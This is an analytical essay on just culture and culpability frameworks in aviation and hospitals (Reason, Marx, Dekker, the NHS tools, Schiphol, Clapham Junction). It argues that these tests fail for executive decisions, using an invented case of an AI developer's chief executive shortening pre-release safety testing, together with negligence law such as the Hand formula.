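# Just culture and restorative accountability for executives, from hospitals and airlines to AI developers

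## What a just culture is and why it was built around frontline work

In a just culture, an organisation does not punish honest mistakes, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An airline or a hospital can correct only the hazards it knows about, and the people who know most about them are often those who have just made a mistake. Many will keep quiet if they expect to lose pay or a licence for admitting it. In a just culture, they know beforehand what they can admit without being punished.

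Just culture took shape in aviation during the 1990s and reached hospitals soon afterwards. It now has followers in rail and shipping, whose accounts appear alongside those of pilots and controllers in *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, defines a just culture as one in which "front-line operators or other persons are not punished for actions ..." that match their experience and training. The definition does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. It does not limit "other persons" by rank, so it does not exclude managers or directors.

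The duty to report in the same law falls mostly on operational roles. It covers pilots in command, air traffic staff, airport safety staff, and people who design, build, maintain, fuel, load, de-ice or tow aircraft. The list does not include an airline's chief executive. Under the law's introductory recitals, governments should not prosecute safety-authority staff for a desk decision about a report if the decision was appropriate when made but later proved wrong. The recitals include no similar protection for airline executives.

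### The reporting argument

The case for a just culture starts from the fact that serious accidents are rare. An organisation that waits for them learns slowly and only after serious harm, so it needs reports of the smaller errors and near misses that often come first. Those reports have to come from people close to the hazard, who will consider how reporting might hurt them. To get these reports, the organisation must therefore stop punishing people for most of what they report.

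James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, gave the argument its standard form. He listed what discourages people from reporting: extra work, doubt that management will act, a natural wish to forget the event, and above all a lack of trust and the fear of reprisals that comes with it. He also used two successful aviation schemes to identify five conditions for getting good reports. Three concern trust: protecting people from discipline as far as practicable, keeping reports confidential, and separating those who collect reports from those who can punish. The other two are quick, useful feedback and a form that is easy to fill in. Because punishment is one of several influences on reporting, its effect is harder to infer from the number of reports.

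David Marx (2001) illustrated the second step with a hypothetical case in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*. A hospital technician draws blood early in the morning from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. To placate her, the technician quickly turns the lights off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rule requires labelling at the bedside. A nurse puts another unlabelled tube nearby. The technician mistakes it for one of her own and labels it, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. Marx asked whether the technician would have mentioned the shortcut if she had expected discipline for knowingly breaking a rule. She might instead have said that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened, and the hospital would have learned nothing about labelling at the nurses' station.

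Marx thought that reporting develops in a fairly regular order. Employees first report broken equipment, which carries no risk of retaliation, then one another's errors, then their own errors, and finally their own deliberate departures from the rules. Reports of this last kind can matter a great deal. One US airline found that over half of its technicians' errors involved departures from procedure that had become normal practice. Hospitals at the time were far from that stage. The Harvard physician Lucian Leape, whose testimony to Congress Marx summarised, estimated that 2 to 3 per cent of major errors reached hospital reporting systems.

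The longest-running evidence comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has operated for American aviation since 1976. NASA cannot punish anyone, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can, and it agreed to waive fines and licence suspensions for people who report to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA had found no violation by the same person in the previous five years. The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and, by Reason's account, more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s, with over 30,000 in 1995. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of 8,841 a month for 2023, and its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, has since reported more than 10,000 a month.

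Growth on that scale would be unlikely if the workforce feared the scheme. It is weaker evidence of how much the waiver contributed, because aviation expanded over the same decades and nobody ran a scheme without the waiver for comparison. A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from penalties, so an unknown share of the reports must be a form of insurance.

British Airways instead required flight crew to report safety events and did not make the reports anonymous. In exchange, it promised not to discipline people over reported incidents, except in the rare case where someone took a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training would have taken. According to Reason, the filing rate more than tripled between 1990, when the scheme began, and 1995. He also says that reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and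 the first half of 1995, which may be more informative because any new scheme starts from a low base. Fewer serious events amid more reporting would be consistent with the airline fixing the problems its crews reported. However, the airline assigned the risk categories itself, and other changes in those years could have contributed to the fall.

Reason's own evidence on whether more reports lead to fewer accidents was mixed. He described a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. In a follow-up, the researchers trained participants to recognise critical incidents, after which injuries became 56 per cent less severe but no less frequent.

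### The Schiphol prosecution

Most of the evidence on the effects of punishment comes from one case. On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 had begun its take-off in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead. They abandoned the take-off. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety library, gives the legal history. A prosecutor charged three control tower staff: a trainee controller, the trainee's coach and an assistant controller. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about 450 US dollars or 20 days in jail. A higher court heard the appeals in September 2002 and found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

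Incident reports from controllers fell by 50 per cent over the years of the proceedings, according to SKYbrary. Julian Moxon, writing in *Flight International*, attributed the same figure to EUROCONTROL and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic provider, LVNL: "We are still suffering because of it." According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, told a meeting hosted by prosecutors that controllers had refused to report, saying "I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

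The figure calls for caution because the accounts differ and none gives the underlying counts. Brüggen spoke of serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself, whereas the other accounts concern reports from controllers. SKYbrary places the fall during the proceedings, while Moxon presents it as their result. Where the figure can be traced, it usually comes from the air traffic side, which opposed the prosecution. A large fall still seems likely, given how consistently people close to the case remember it, but the evidence doesn't support anything more precise than "about half". The figure also comes from a case involving criminal charges, and an employer's warning letter may have a much milder effect.

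The prosecutor in the case, Astrid Nienhuis, disagreed with LVNL about the trial's effect. She thought LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out altogether, that the criminal response was necessary, and that it gave just culture in the Netherlands a solid start. Relations later improved, and LVNL now contacts the prosecution service after a serious occurrence, while prosecutors wait for the result of its internal investigation. This history is consistent with both views, since a credible threat of prosecution may have helped bring about an arrangement in which prosecutors mostly hold back.

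Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the Schiphol figure. Sidney Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes how, after a fatal 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand, investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors who were pursuing manslaughter charges against the surviving pilots. Other pilots soon began switching off the recorders on their own flights. In Dekker's summary, the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors but not from making them. A 2009 thesis, *What Is the Relationship*, drew on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires and linked more forceful use of the penal code to less willingness to report, though only "in some fields".

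### From Reason to Marx to Dekker

Despite the damage punishment does, Reason thought organisations should keep it for the small share of unsafe acts that warrant sanctions, sometimes severe ones, such as sabotage, drug use on duty or reckless rule-breaking. He argued that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with frontline workers, who usually know which colleagues habitually bend the rules and notice when they get away with it. He estimated that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts were blameless. Organisations needed an agreed way to tell these from the culpable ones, so he sketched a culpability decision tree, a fixed series of questions for judging how much blame an unsafe act deserves.

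Marx was an aircraft engineer who had since taken a law degree. Reason had already quoted his complaint that an airline employee needed to be a lawyer to work out whether it was safe to come forward. Marx's 2001 primer brought the idea to American hospitals. In it, he separated human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation, and asked hospital leaders, "Where do you draw the disciplinary line?" He favoured drawing it at recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, so that nobody would lose their job over an honest slip, even if a patient came to harm. Marx told PSNet, a US patient safety website, that early safety advocates had wanted people to come forward so that organisations could fix their systems, but that individuals' choices had also contributed to what went wrong. His scheme was an attempt to address both the systems and the choices.

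Dekker accepted the reporting argument but criticised the idea of a line between acceptable and culpable acts. He argued that people assign culpability afterwards, by choosing one description of events over others, rather than finding it in the act itself. His example was a surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The deaths could be described as a crime, as a failure to check the skills of doctors arriving from abroad, or as a staffing problem in a hospital that gave the surgeon medical students as assistants when he needed junior doctors. Each description suggests a different remedy and makes different people responsible. Dekker therefore thought the critical question was who gets to draw the line. He also contrasted backward-looking accountability, which is about blame and sanction, with forward-looking accountability, which is about what needs to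 change and who must change it. The forward-looking kind later fed into restorative just culture, in which people ask who was hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need.

### Frontline acts and executive decisions

All three authors wrote chiefly about frontline staff, the people who directly operate the hazardous system, such as nurses, pilots and technicians. An executive is a senior manager or director who sets the budgets, goals, rules and deadlines under which others work. Accident specialists draw a related distinction between active and latent failures. Active failures do immediate damage and usually happen at the controls. Latent failures, which designers and senior decision-makers may introduce years earlier, do no damage until something triggers them.

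The Schiphol tower had both individual mistakes and problems in how the work was set up. The assistant controller passed on a mistaken idea of where the towed aircraft was, and the trainee cleared the Delta flight for take-off. But the assistant had no screen that could show the ground radar, and a newly installed panel had ambiguous labels on the buttons that controlled the stop lights at the runway crossing. The trainee's coach was also working as tower supervisor. LVNL's own investigators made 23 recommendations, all about arrangements such as design, staffing and handovers. Yet the prosecutor charged only the three people on duty, not those who had approved the panel or decided the staffing. LVNL argued that the prosecutor should have charged the organisation, since it had trained the controllers, built the system and devised the procedure, but LVNL didn't name any particular person within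 it.

Just culture grew up around frontline staff such as air traffic controllers, rather than executives, because frontline staff hold information that an organisation cannot easily get without protecting them from punishment. Executive decisions leave more of a record. Budgets, rosters and minutes show what a company spent on training or how many people it put on a shift, so the company can find these out without anyone admitting to them. The records are incomplete, because a director may brush aside a warning heard in a corridor that no document mentions, so candour from executives has some value too. But the reason for leniency towards a nurse does not extend to a hospital's chief executive without further argument.

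Fairness also works differently for executives than for frontline workers. Much of the sympathy for frontline workers rests on their lack of control, as with the controller who did not choose the panel. The same reasoning implicates the people who did choose it, and an executive who blames the system may be blaming their own work. Marx wrote his primer for health care executives, but it presents them as people who decide on discipline, not as people who might face it. An executive who may also be the judge has an interest in the answer because, as Reason observed, blaming those closest to the hazard deflects blame from the organisation as a whole. Dekker saw a similar danger in placing prosecutors inside an aviation regulator, which might pursue an individual to play down its own part in an incident.

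None of this makes executives culpable by default. They also work with limited money and incomplete information, under targets that a board, an owner or a government may have set. Dekker wrote that managers who demand results without giving staff the authority to achieve them may deserve to answer for it, but may have received the same impossible goals from above. More recent statements of just culture do include senior managers. The manifesto EUROCONTROL printed in 2023 addresses people in every role, including management, and describes the system as the main influence on performance, but it gives no guidance on how to judge the people who design and pay for that system.

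## How a culpability decision tree sorts an unsafe act

Guidance on judging an act is much more detailed for frontline staff. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason designed his culpability decision tree for acts that had contributed to an accident or a near miss. These events usually involve several unsafe acts, sometimes by different people, and he meant each act to go through the tree separately.

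Reason took his principle from criminal law, where a crime usually requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. He rejected the harsher standard that Lord Denning, an English judge, set in a 1978 dismissal case. Denning held that in some highly skilled work, where the smallest lapse could be disastrous, one failure justified dismissal. Reason pointed out that everyone who does such work eventually makes an error, so employers who applied this standard consistently would have to dismiss them all.

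### The questions in Reason's tree

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? | Sabotage or other deliberate damage | Go to 2 |
| 2. Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if there was a medical reason | Go to 3 |
| 3. Was the person knowingly violating safe operating procedures? | Possible reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation | Go to 4 |
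| 4. Does the act pass the substitution test? | Go to 6 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Were there gaps in the person's training, selection or experience? | System-induced error | Possible negligent error |
| 6. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless error, but with corrective training or counselling | Blameless error |

If someone intended the damage, Reason thought the case probably belonged in the criminal courts. Everyone else moves on to the second question, including people who did something by accident and people who acted as they intended but did not expect the result.

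Taking drugs or alcohol is usually a choice, so Reason considered it highly culpable, but he made some allowance for illness. His example was a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard an altitude of 7,500 feet as 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. When the aircraft came out of cloud, the ground was little more than 200 feet away, and the captain reacted just in time. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that can cause drowsiness and nausea. Reason called this reprehensible, though less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

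Knowingly breaking a rule is not always reckless, because some procedures are wrong or unworkable and staff have to depart from them to get the job done. Reason suggested that a "jury" of the person's peers might decide whether the procedure was at fault. Even if it was sound and easy to consult, someone must still decide whether the person took a deliberate and unjustifiable risk, so the tree calls this only a "possible" reckless violation. A slip is more culpable if it happens while someone is knowingly breaking a rule, because rule-breaking makes both errors and harm more likely.

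An error is negligent if a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided its result. The final question, about past unsafe acts, does not necessarily bear on blame. Some people are consistently more absent-minded than others, and Reason thought a pilot or control room operator with this trait might need retraining or a different job.

Reason considered deliberate damage and substance abuse without a medical reason wholly unacceptable, and he drew his clearest line between these and the other outcomes. His grey area covers substance abuse with mitigation, both kinds of violation, and the possible negligent error. System-induced violations are a slightly odd inclusion, since he also wrote that in such cases the problem lies more with the system than with the individual. He considered the remaining outcomes blameless unless there were aggravating factors, and his estimate of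 90 per cent or more refers to these. The estimate is an informed guess based on experience, and he gave no count of cases.

### The substitution test

Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation human factors, devised the test in the fourth question. The manager imagines someone from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place and asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked to those involved at the time. Johnston thought that if the answer is no, blame would only obscure faults in the system and fall on one of its victims.

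Reason suggested also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same or something similar. When he explained how to use the test in his tree, he asked whether an equally competent and well-motivated person could make the same kind of error. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, also uses "could" for this question in its version of the tree.

The choice between "would" and "could" can change the result for rare slips. Suppose that competent technicians forget a particular step once in a thousand jobs. A replacement would probably have remembered it that day, so the act fails Johnston's test. It passes Reason's version, because no honest colleague could be sure of always remembering the step. Johnston's wording therefore works better for judgements and habits than for lapses of memory, which Reason regarded, along with slips, as generally the least blameworthy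 errors.

### Marx's three behaviours

Marx's 2001 primer had four categories, which he acknowledged could overlap within a single event. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he used three: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. He had expanded the list to five by 2019, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), but the three-category version remains common in hospitals.

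*The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, by the US patient safety organisation ECRI, explains how to respond to each type of behaviour. Human error is unintentional, such as transposing the digits of a dose. Managers should console the person and redesign the system. At-risk behaviour is a choice by someone who has stopped noticing the risk or wrongly believes it is insignificant or justified, such as a nurse who skips an identity check because she knows the patient. Managers should coach her to see the risk, and should remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive. Reckless behaviour, such as operating on a patient while drunk, may warrant discipline.

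Under this scheme, culpability depends on whether someone knowingly took a serious risk, not on whether they knowingly broke a rule. ECRI warns that employers often treat every knowing violation as reckless when most are at-risk behaviour. For example, the hospital technician who labelled blood tubes away from the bedside knew the rule, so if the rule was workable, Reason's tree would class her act as a possible reckless violation. Marx concluded that she was not reckless, because she saw no significant risk in what she did. That seems fairer to her, but it makes the result depend on what she believed, and a manager may have little evidence of that beyond her own account.

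Marx also wanted managers to ignore how much harm resulted. In another case from his primer, a technologist needed a second person to check a unit of blood but did not want to speak to her supervisor, with whom she did not get along, so she forged an absent colleague's initials. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed, yet Marx considered her more culpable than the technician whose patient had a transfusion reaction. But he told PSNet that hospitals tended to pursue the last person to touch an injured patient and to overlook risky conduct that had done no damage. He also found that hospital staff had very different ideas about how to hold a doctor and a nurse accountable when both had failed to clean their hands.

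The boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour depends partly on what an employer tolerates. Marx said everyone would call a doctor reckless for entering an operating theatre without scrubbing in. Doctors on ward rounds, however, probably followed hand hygiene standards only about half the time, and their colleagues accepted the lapses. A hospital could declare a practice reckless, but staff would soon drift back to it if the hospital failed to act on violations.

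### The NHS guide and its replacement

England's National Health Service adapted Reason's approach for its managers. NHS England's *A just culture guide*, from 2018, replaced an earlier decision tree based on his work. Managers were to use it only when they had a specific concern about an individual, and to consider one action or failure to act at a time. It had five tests, in this order:

1. Deliberate harm: did the person intend to cause harm?
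2. Health: were there signs of substance abuse or of physical or mental illness?
3. Foresight: was there an agreed protocol or accepted practice that was workable and in routine use, and did the person knowingly depart from it?
4. Substitution: would comparable peers have behaved the same way, had the person missed training that those peers received, or had senior staff failed to supervise?
5. Mitigating circumstances: was there anything else that significantly reduced the person's responsibility?

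Under the guide, action against a person was unlikely to be appropriate if any part of the foresight test or the substitution test came out in their favour. Someone who had knowingly broken a workable rule could therefore still escape blame if their peers would have done the same. In Reason's tree, such a person never reaches the substitution test.

NHS England published its *Being fair tool* (2025) in May 2025, and Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture* confirms that it replaced the older guide in England. An organisation can use the new tool only after it has at least begun a review of the wider system and that review has raised concerns about an individual. Someone from the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team then work through the questions together.

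NHS England also changed the order of the tests, which is now substitution, foresight, deliberate harm, health and mitigating circumstances. The review of an ordinary error can end before anyone asks whether the person had been drinking, unless there is a continuing concern about recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. The foresight test no longer includes a question about knowingly departing from a protocol. In Wales, Improvement Cymru's *A Just Culture Guide* still follows the older English order.

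### The Clapham Junction technician

Reason's example of a system-induced error was the faulty wiring that caused the Clapham Junction rail crash in London on 12 December 1988. The crash killed 35 people and injured 484, according to *Report 19/2018* (2018) by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators. The barrister Anthony Hidden led the public inquiry, and JESIP, a British emergency services programme, provides his report as *Clapham Rail Crash* (2022).

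On Sunday 27 November, a senior technician was rewiring equipment that controlled a signal. He connected a new wire but left the old one attached to its fuse. He pushed the other end of the old wire aside but did not insulate it, cut it short or tie it back. Two weeks later he replaced the unit next to it, and the movement let the bare end return to its old position and carry current to the signal. The next morning the signal failed to show red when a train had stopped ahead, and another train ran into the back of the stopped train.

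Hidden separated the technician's habits from his slips. He habitually left old wires long and loose, and in 16 years nobody had told him this was wrong. He had attended only a few short courses, and had reached his senior grade through a change in staffing arrangements rather than an examination. The same habits were widespread among technicians and even supervisors in his department. At the inquiry, British Rail's own barrister told him that British Rail was to blame for these practices.

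Leaving the old wire on the fuse and failing to insulate the other end were out of character for the technician. Hidden concluded that someone had interrupted him and that he then wrongly believed he had finished. The technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks, and Hidden thought this had dulled his concentration. Written instructions required an independent count of the wires, which would have exposed the error. Neither the supervisor nor the testing engineer did one, and the supervisor had never received the instructions.

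In Reason's tree, the technician quickly reaches the substitution test, since he did not intend harm or knowingly violate a procedure. Reason thought he failed the test because he was largely self-taught and had picked up bad practices without adequate training or supervision. But because of these gaps in his training, the tree classifies his act as a system-induced error, for which he was largely blameless.

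Hidden's findings complicate the case. Johnston's test replaces the technician with someone of comparable experience, and another technician from the same department would probably have left the wire long and loose too. The habits therefore seem to pass the test, which would clear the technician of blame in fewer steps than Reason took.

The slips are harder to excuse. A colleague would probably have removed the old wire, so leaving it in place fails Johnston's test. Poor training doesn't explain the slip, because the wiring diagram clearly showed that the wire had to come off, and the technician could not understand how he had left it there. Under a strict reading, Reason's tree then classifies the slip as a possible negligent error, which is in the grey area. His looser wording would avoid this result, since few colleagues working seven days a week could be sure of never making such a slip.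 Marx's scheme avoids it more directly by treating the slip as human error. The 2025 NHS tool also weighs against blame, because it includes a question about supervision and the supervisor never entered the room that day.

Hidden was less lenient than Reason. He wrote that the technician carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", though many others shared it. The two conclusions are compatible if someone can be responsible for causing harm without deserving punishment.

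### What the tools assume

All these tools assume one identifiable act, a known person who did it, a rule or accepted practice that already existed, and a group of comparable peers. They leave open Dekker's question of who gets to choose the category, which he also raised with the Flight Safety Foundation.

Judging each act separately can change the verdict, as it did for the Clapham technician's habits and slips. But some causes of the crash were not single acts. A fairly junior employee had planned the weekend work about two years earlier, based on staffing levels at the time, and nobody more senior revised the plan as skilled workers left. Nobody chose the weekend crew, which consisted of whoever had signed up for overtime. It is hard to say which of these a manager would put through the tree.

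Most of the questions also concern one person's mind, health or record, so a manager needs to know what that person intended, whether they had taken drugs or alcohol, and what training they had received.

The foresight test relies most clearly on an existing rule. If there was no agreed protocol or accepted practice, the NHS tools generally steer managers away from action against the individual. Marx's scheme depends less on written rules, but ECRI describes reckless people as knowing that their behaviour is not the norm, which is hard to show when no norm has formed. People doing new kinds of work may therefore get the benefit of the doubt simply because nobody has written the rules yet.

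The substitution test works best when many people do the same job with similar training. Even then, it only measures whether an act was normal for the group. At Clapham, an entire department had unsafe habits, so a technician's colleagues could have cleared him by saying they would have done the same. Clearing the technicians would have been fair, because people above them were responsible for setting and checking the department's standards.

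## Why the same tests fail on executive decisions

The culpability tools compare conduct with an existing rule or practice, but executives set many of the rules and practices in their own organisations. A dangerous executive decision may therefore not depart from any norm, leaving the tools little to measure it against.

### An invented release decision

In a hypothetical case, a company that trains advanced AI models has a policy of testing each model's safety for six weeks before release. The chief executive wrote the policy and can amend it. Two rivals are about to launch, so the head of product proposes cutting the tests to two weeks.

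Over the next three weeks, the head of safety warns that two weeks is enough to cover hacking and weapons but not long conversations about health, then accepts the shorter plan in exchange for monitoring after launch. The finance director estimates the cost of a delay, the company's lawyer checks the terms of use, and the board hears a short summary. The chief executive then amends the policy. Three months after launch, hundreds of users end up in hospital after following the model's advice to change their medication, and some die.

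Real companies have faced similar pressure. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report, states that OpenAI's GPT-4 had six months of testing, while its later model o3 had only days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter.

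Two lawsuits allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left too little time for safety testing of GPT-4o, which the company released in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), one family's complaint alleges that he brought the deadline forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. Neither allegation is a court finding, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

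### The chief executive's path through the tree

The invented chief executive was sober and meant to shorten the tests but not to hurt anyone, so she reaches Reason's question of whether she knowingly violated a safe procedure. She did not, because she changed the procedure first. If she had kept the six-week rule and launched after two weeks anyway, her answer would have pointed toward a possible reckless violation, even though the danger to users would have been the same.

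A surgeon, an aircraft operator and the promoter of a circus tightrope act all foresee that somebody might die. Under the legal test that Reason borrowed in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, they are reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, which depends on the social value of the activity and the probability of the harm. A decision to shorten a testing schedule needs the same judgement, but under the decision tree nobody considers whether the risk was justifiable unless the person has broken a rule. A law could supply a rule that the chief executive cannot rewrite, though only for risks that legislators have already thought of.

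The substitution test comes next. The chief executive's closest peers are the heads of rival companies, who are also hurrying to launch. They would probably have done the same, so she passes. Reason's suggested jury of peers doesn't help, since the jurors would be judging conduct like their own. Unless she has a history of unsafe acts, the tree classifies a decision she deliberated over for three weeks as a blameless error.

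Clearing a technician directs attention to a system that someone more senior can fix. Here, part of the system is the chief executive's own work, and the rest is a market in which companies hurry because their rivals do. Each executive can then cite the others' launches to excuse her own. A chief executive who passes the test has conformed to her industry, but she may still have been careless.

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) found the same flaw in the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse clears one person, it also clears each possible replacement, so nobody is responsible. The regress is the same even though Thompson was writing about who causes a harm and Johnston about who deserves blame.

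Marx's scheme works better when no rule was broken, because it can still classify the conduct as reckless. However, if the chief executive sincerely thought the risk was small, or that competition justified it, her conduct counts as at-risk behaviour. The remedy for that is for a manager to coach her and make the shortcut less attractive, but she has no manager, and the shortcut is attractive because it gains market share.

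The harm also came late and through other people. Users chose to follow the advice, and the monitoring team may have missed early complaints. An investigator who works backwards from the injuries will reach the monitoring team long before the chief executive. Lawyers call an event that breaks the chain of causation a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers with weak safety standards should be able to use this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The patients in the invented case only asked about their medicines, so the defence would be weak.

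### The tugs without radios

Under negligence law, following common practice does not necessarily excuse a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered two tugs that had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. A station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug received them because the masters' own radios did not work and the tugs' owner had supplied none. At the time, only one company in the coastal trade supplied its tugs with radios.

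Judge Learned Hand treated the masters' seamanship and the owner's equipment differently. He looked at other masters to work out what a prudent one would have done with a forecast. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater that day, and masters who had received the morning forecast testified about why. This comparison is close to Johnston's test. But Hand did not treat the trade's habits as decisive for the missing radios, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court held the tugs liable.

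The same division would make sense in a just culture. Frontline staff could still rely on the substitution test, but the executives who equip them and set their deadlines could not.

Hand's ruling was narrower than his famous phrase suggests. He added that the trade had no real custom about radios, since some tugs carried them and some did not, so he did not have to condemn a universal practice. Later courts have gone further. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court set its own standard for eye doctors, who did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. American courts now commonly treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence.

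*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that custom should not set the limit of an AI developer's duty of care. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and argues that developers have a duty to act on safety logs and risk assessments because these are available, just as tug operators had a duty to monitor the weather because radios were available. In the invented case, the head of safety's warning was one such assessment. The company had been running six weeks of tests until then, so it could hardly call them impractical.

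The comparison is weaker on how reliable the precautions were, because a working radio would almost certainly have picked up the forecast, while four more weeks of testing might not have exposed the bad medical advice.

### Putting numbers on four weeks

Hand later proposed a way to decide which precautions are worth taking in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge moored in New York Harbor. Its attendant went ashore one afternoon in January 1944. The next day, after a tug's crew readjusted the barge's mooring lines, the barge broke loose and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

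Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the attendant had some excuse for being absent. He left open whether custom should decide if one was required at night, so even he did not think custom was always irrelevant.

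For the invented release, suppose that four more weeks of testing would cost the company $40 million and that a dangerous fault would do $2 billion of harm to users. Suppose also that the chance of such a fault reaching users is 5 per cent after two weeks of tests and 2 per cent after six. Some danger remains even after the full programme, so the extra weeks get credit only for the 3 percentage points they remove:

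- Burden: B = $40 million
- Expected harm avoided: P × L = 0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million

The burden is smaller than the harm avoided, so cutting the tests was negligent. But if the extra weeks of testing would have lowered the chance only from 5 to 4 per cent, they would have avoided $20 million of expected harm, and cutting them was reasonable. Cutting the tests is negligent only if they would have lowered the chance by more than 2 percentage points, and probably no developer could estimate the benefit of its tests that precisely.

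The burden also depends on what rivals do. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million is business the company would lose to rivals that launch first. If all of them waited too, that loss would disappear and B would fall to $10 million, which is less than even the lower estimate of harm avoided. Even if they don't wait, there is a good case for leaving out the $30 million, because one company's lost sales are largely another's gain. But agreeing to wait carries legal risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports a suit over an alleged agreement between the four companies to slow down.

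Very large losses make the calculation harder still. If the extra weeks also removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, that would add $100 million to the harm avoided, more than everything else in the example. Nobody has good data on either the probability or the size of such a loss. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other groups against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so others would bear most of a loss on that scale, and the company has less reason to avoid it than the formula implies.

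*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute whether negligence should depend only on this comparison. It also warns against letting developers claim that they can accurately predict a product's benefits but could not have predicted its harms. The comparison also leaves out who gains and who loses. The company saves the $40 million, while the users bear the $2 billion without having had any say.

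For just culture, the formula's biggest omission is that it ignores the person who made the decision and assesses only the precaution. A chief executive who studied the safety warning gets the same result as one who never opened it. That may be good enough for deciding whether a company owes compensation, but not for deciding whether an executive should keep her job. Reason regarded negligence as much less culpable than recklessness, and under the business judgment rule, American courts are reluctant to second-guess directors' informed decisions.

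### The problem of many hands

Even if the company was clearly negligent, it still has to be decided which people should answer for it. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

When an investigator applies Reason's tree to the release decision one act at a time, each person's contribution looks defensible. The head of product made a proposal, which was his job. The head of safety objected and then compromised. The finance director and the lawyer answered the questions they were given. The board trusted the summary, and the chief executive could say that her own head of safety had agreed.

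The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of Thompson's problem. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome that none of them is responsible for. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The invented case looks more like fragmentation. The head of product is responsible for pressing for an early date, the head of safety for accepting a plan with a known gap, and the chief executive for approving it.

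Thompson thinks investigators can usually trace more responsibility to individuals than they expect if they describe the outcome narrowly. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the injuries, but only a few could decide to launch without the health tests. He also rejects two common excuses. Executives who plead ignorance are still responsible if they should have known that rushing a job makes such mistakes more likely, even if they didn't foresee the particular mistake. Executives who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options. The chief executive may have had to launch something that month, but she could have released the model to a small group first or blocked it from giving advice about medication.

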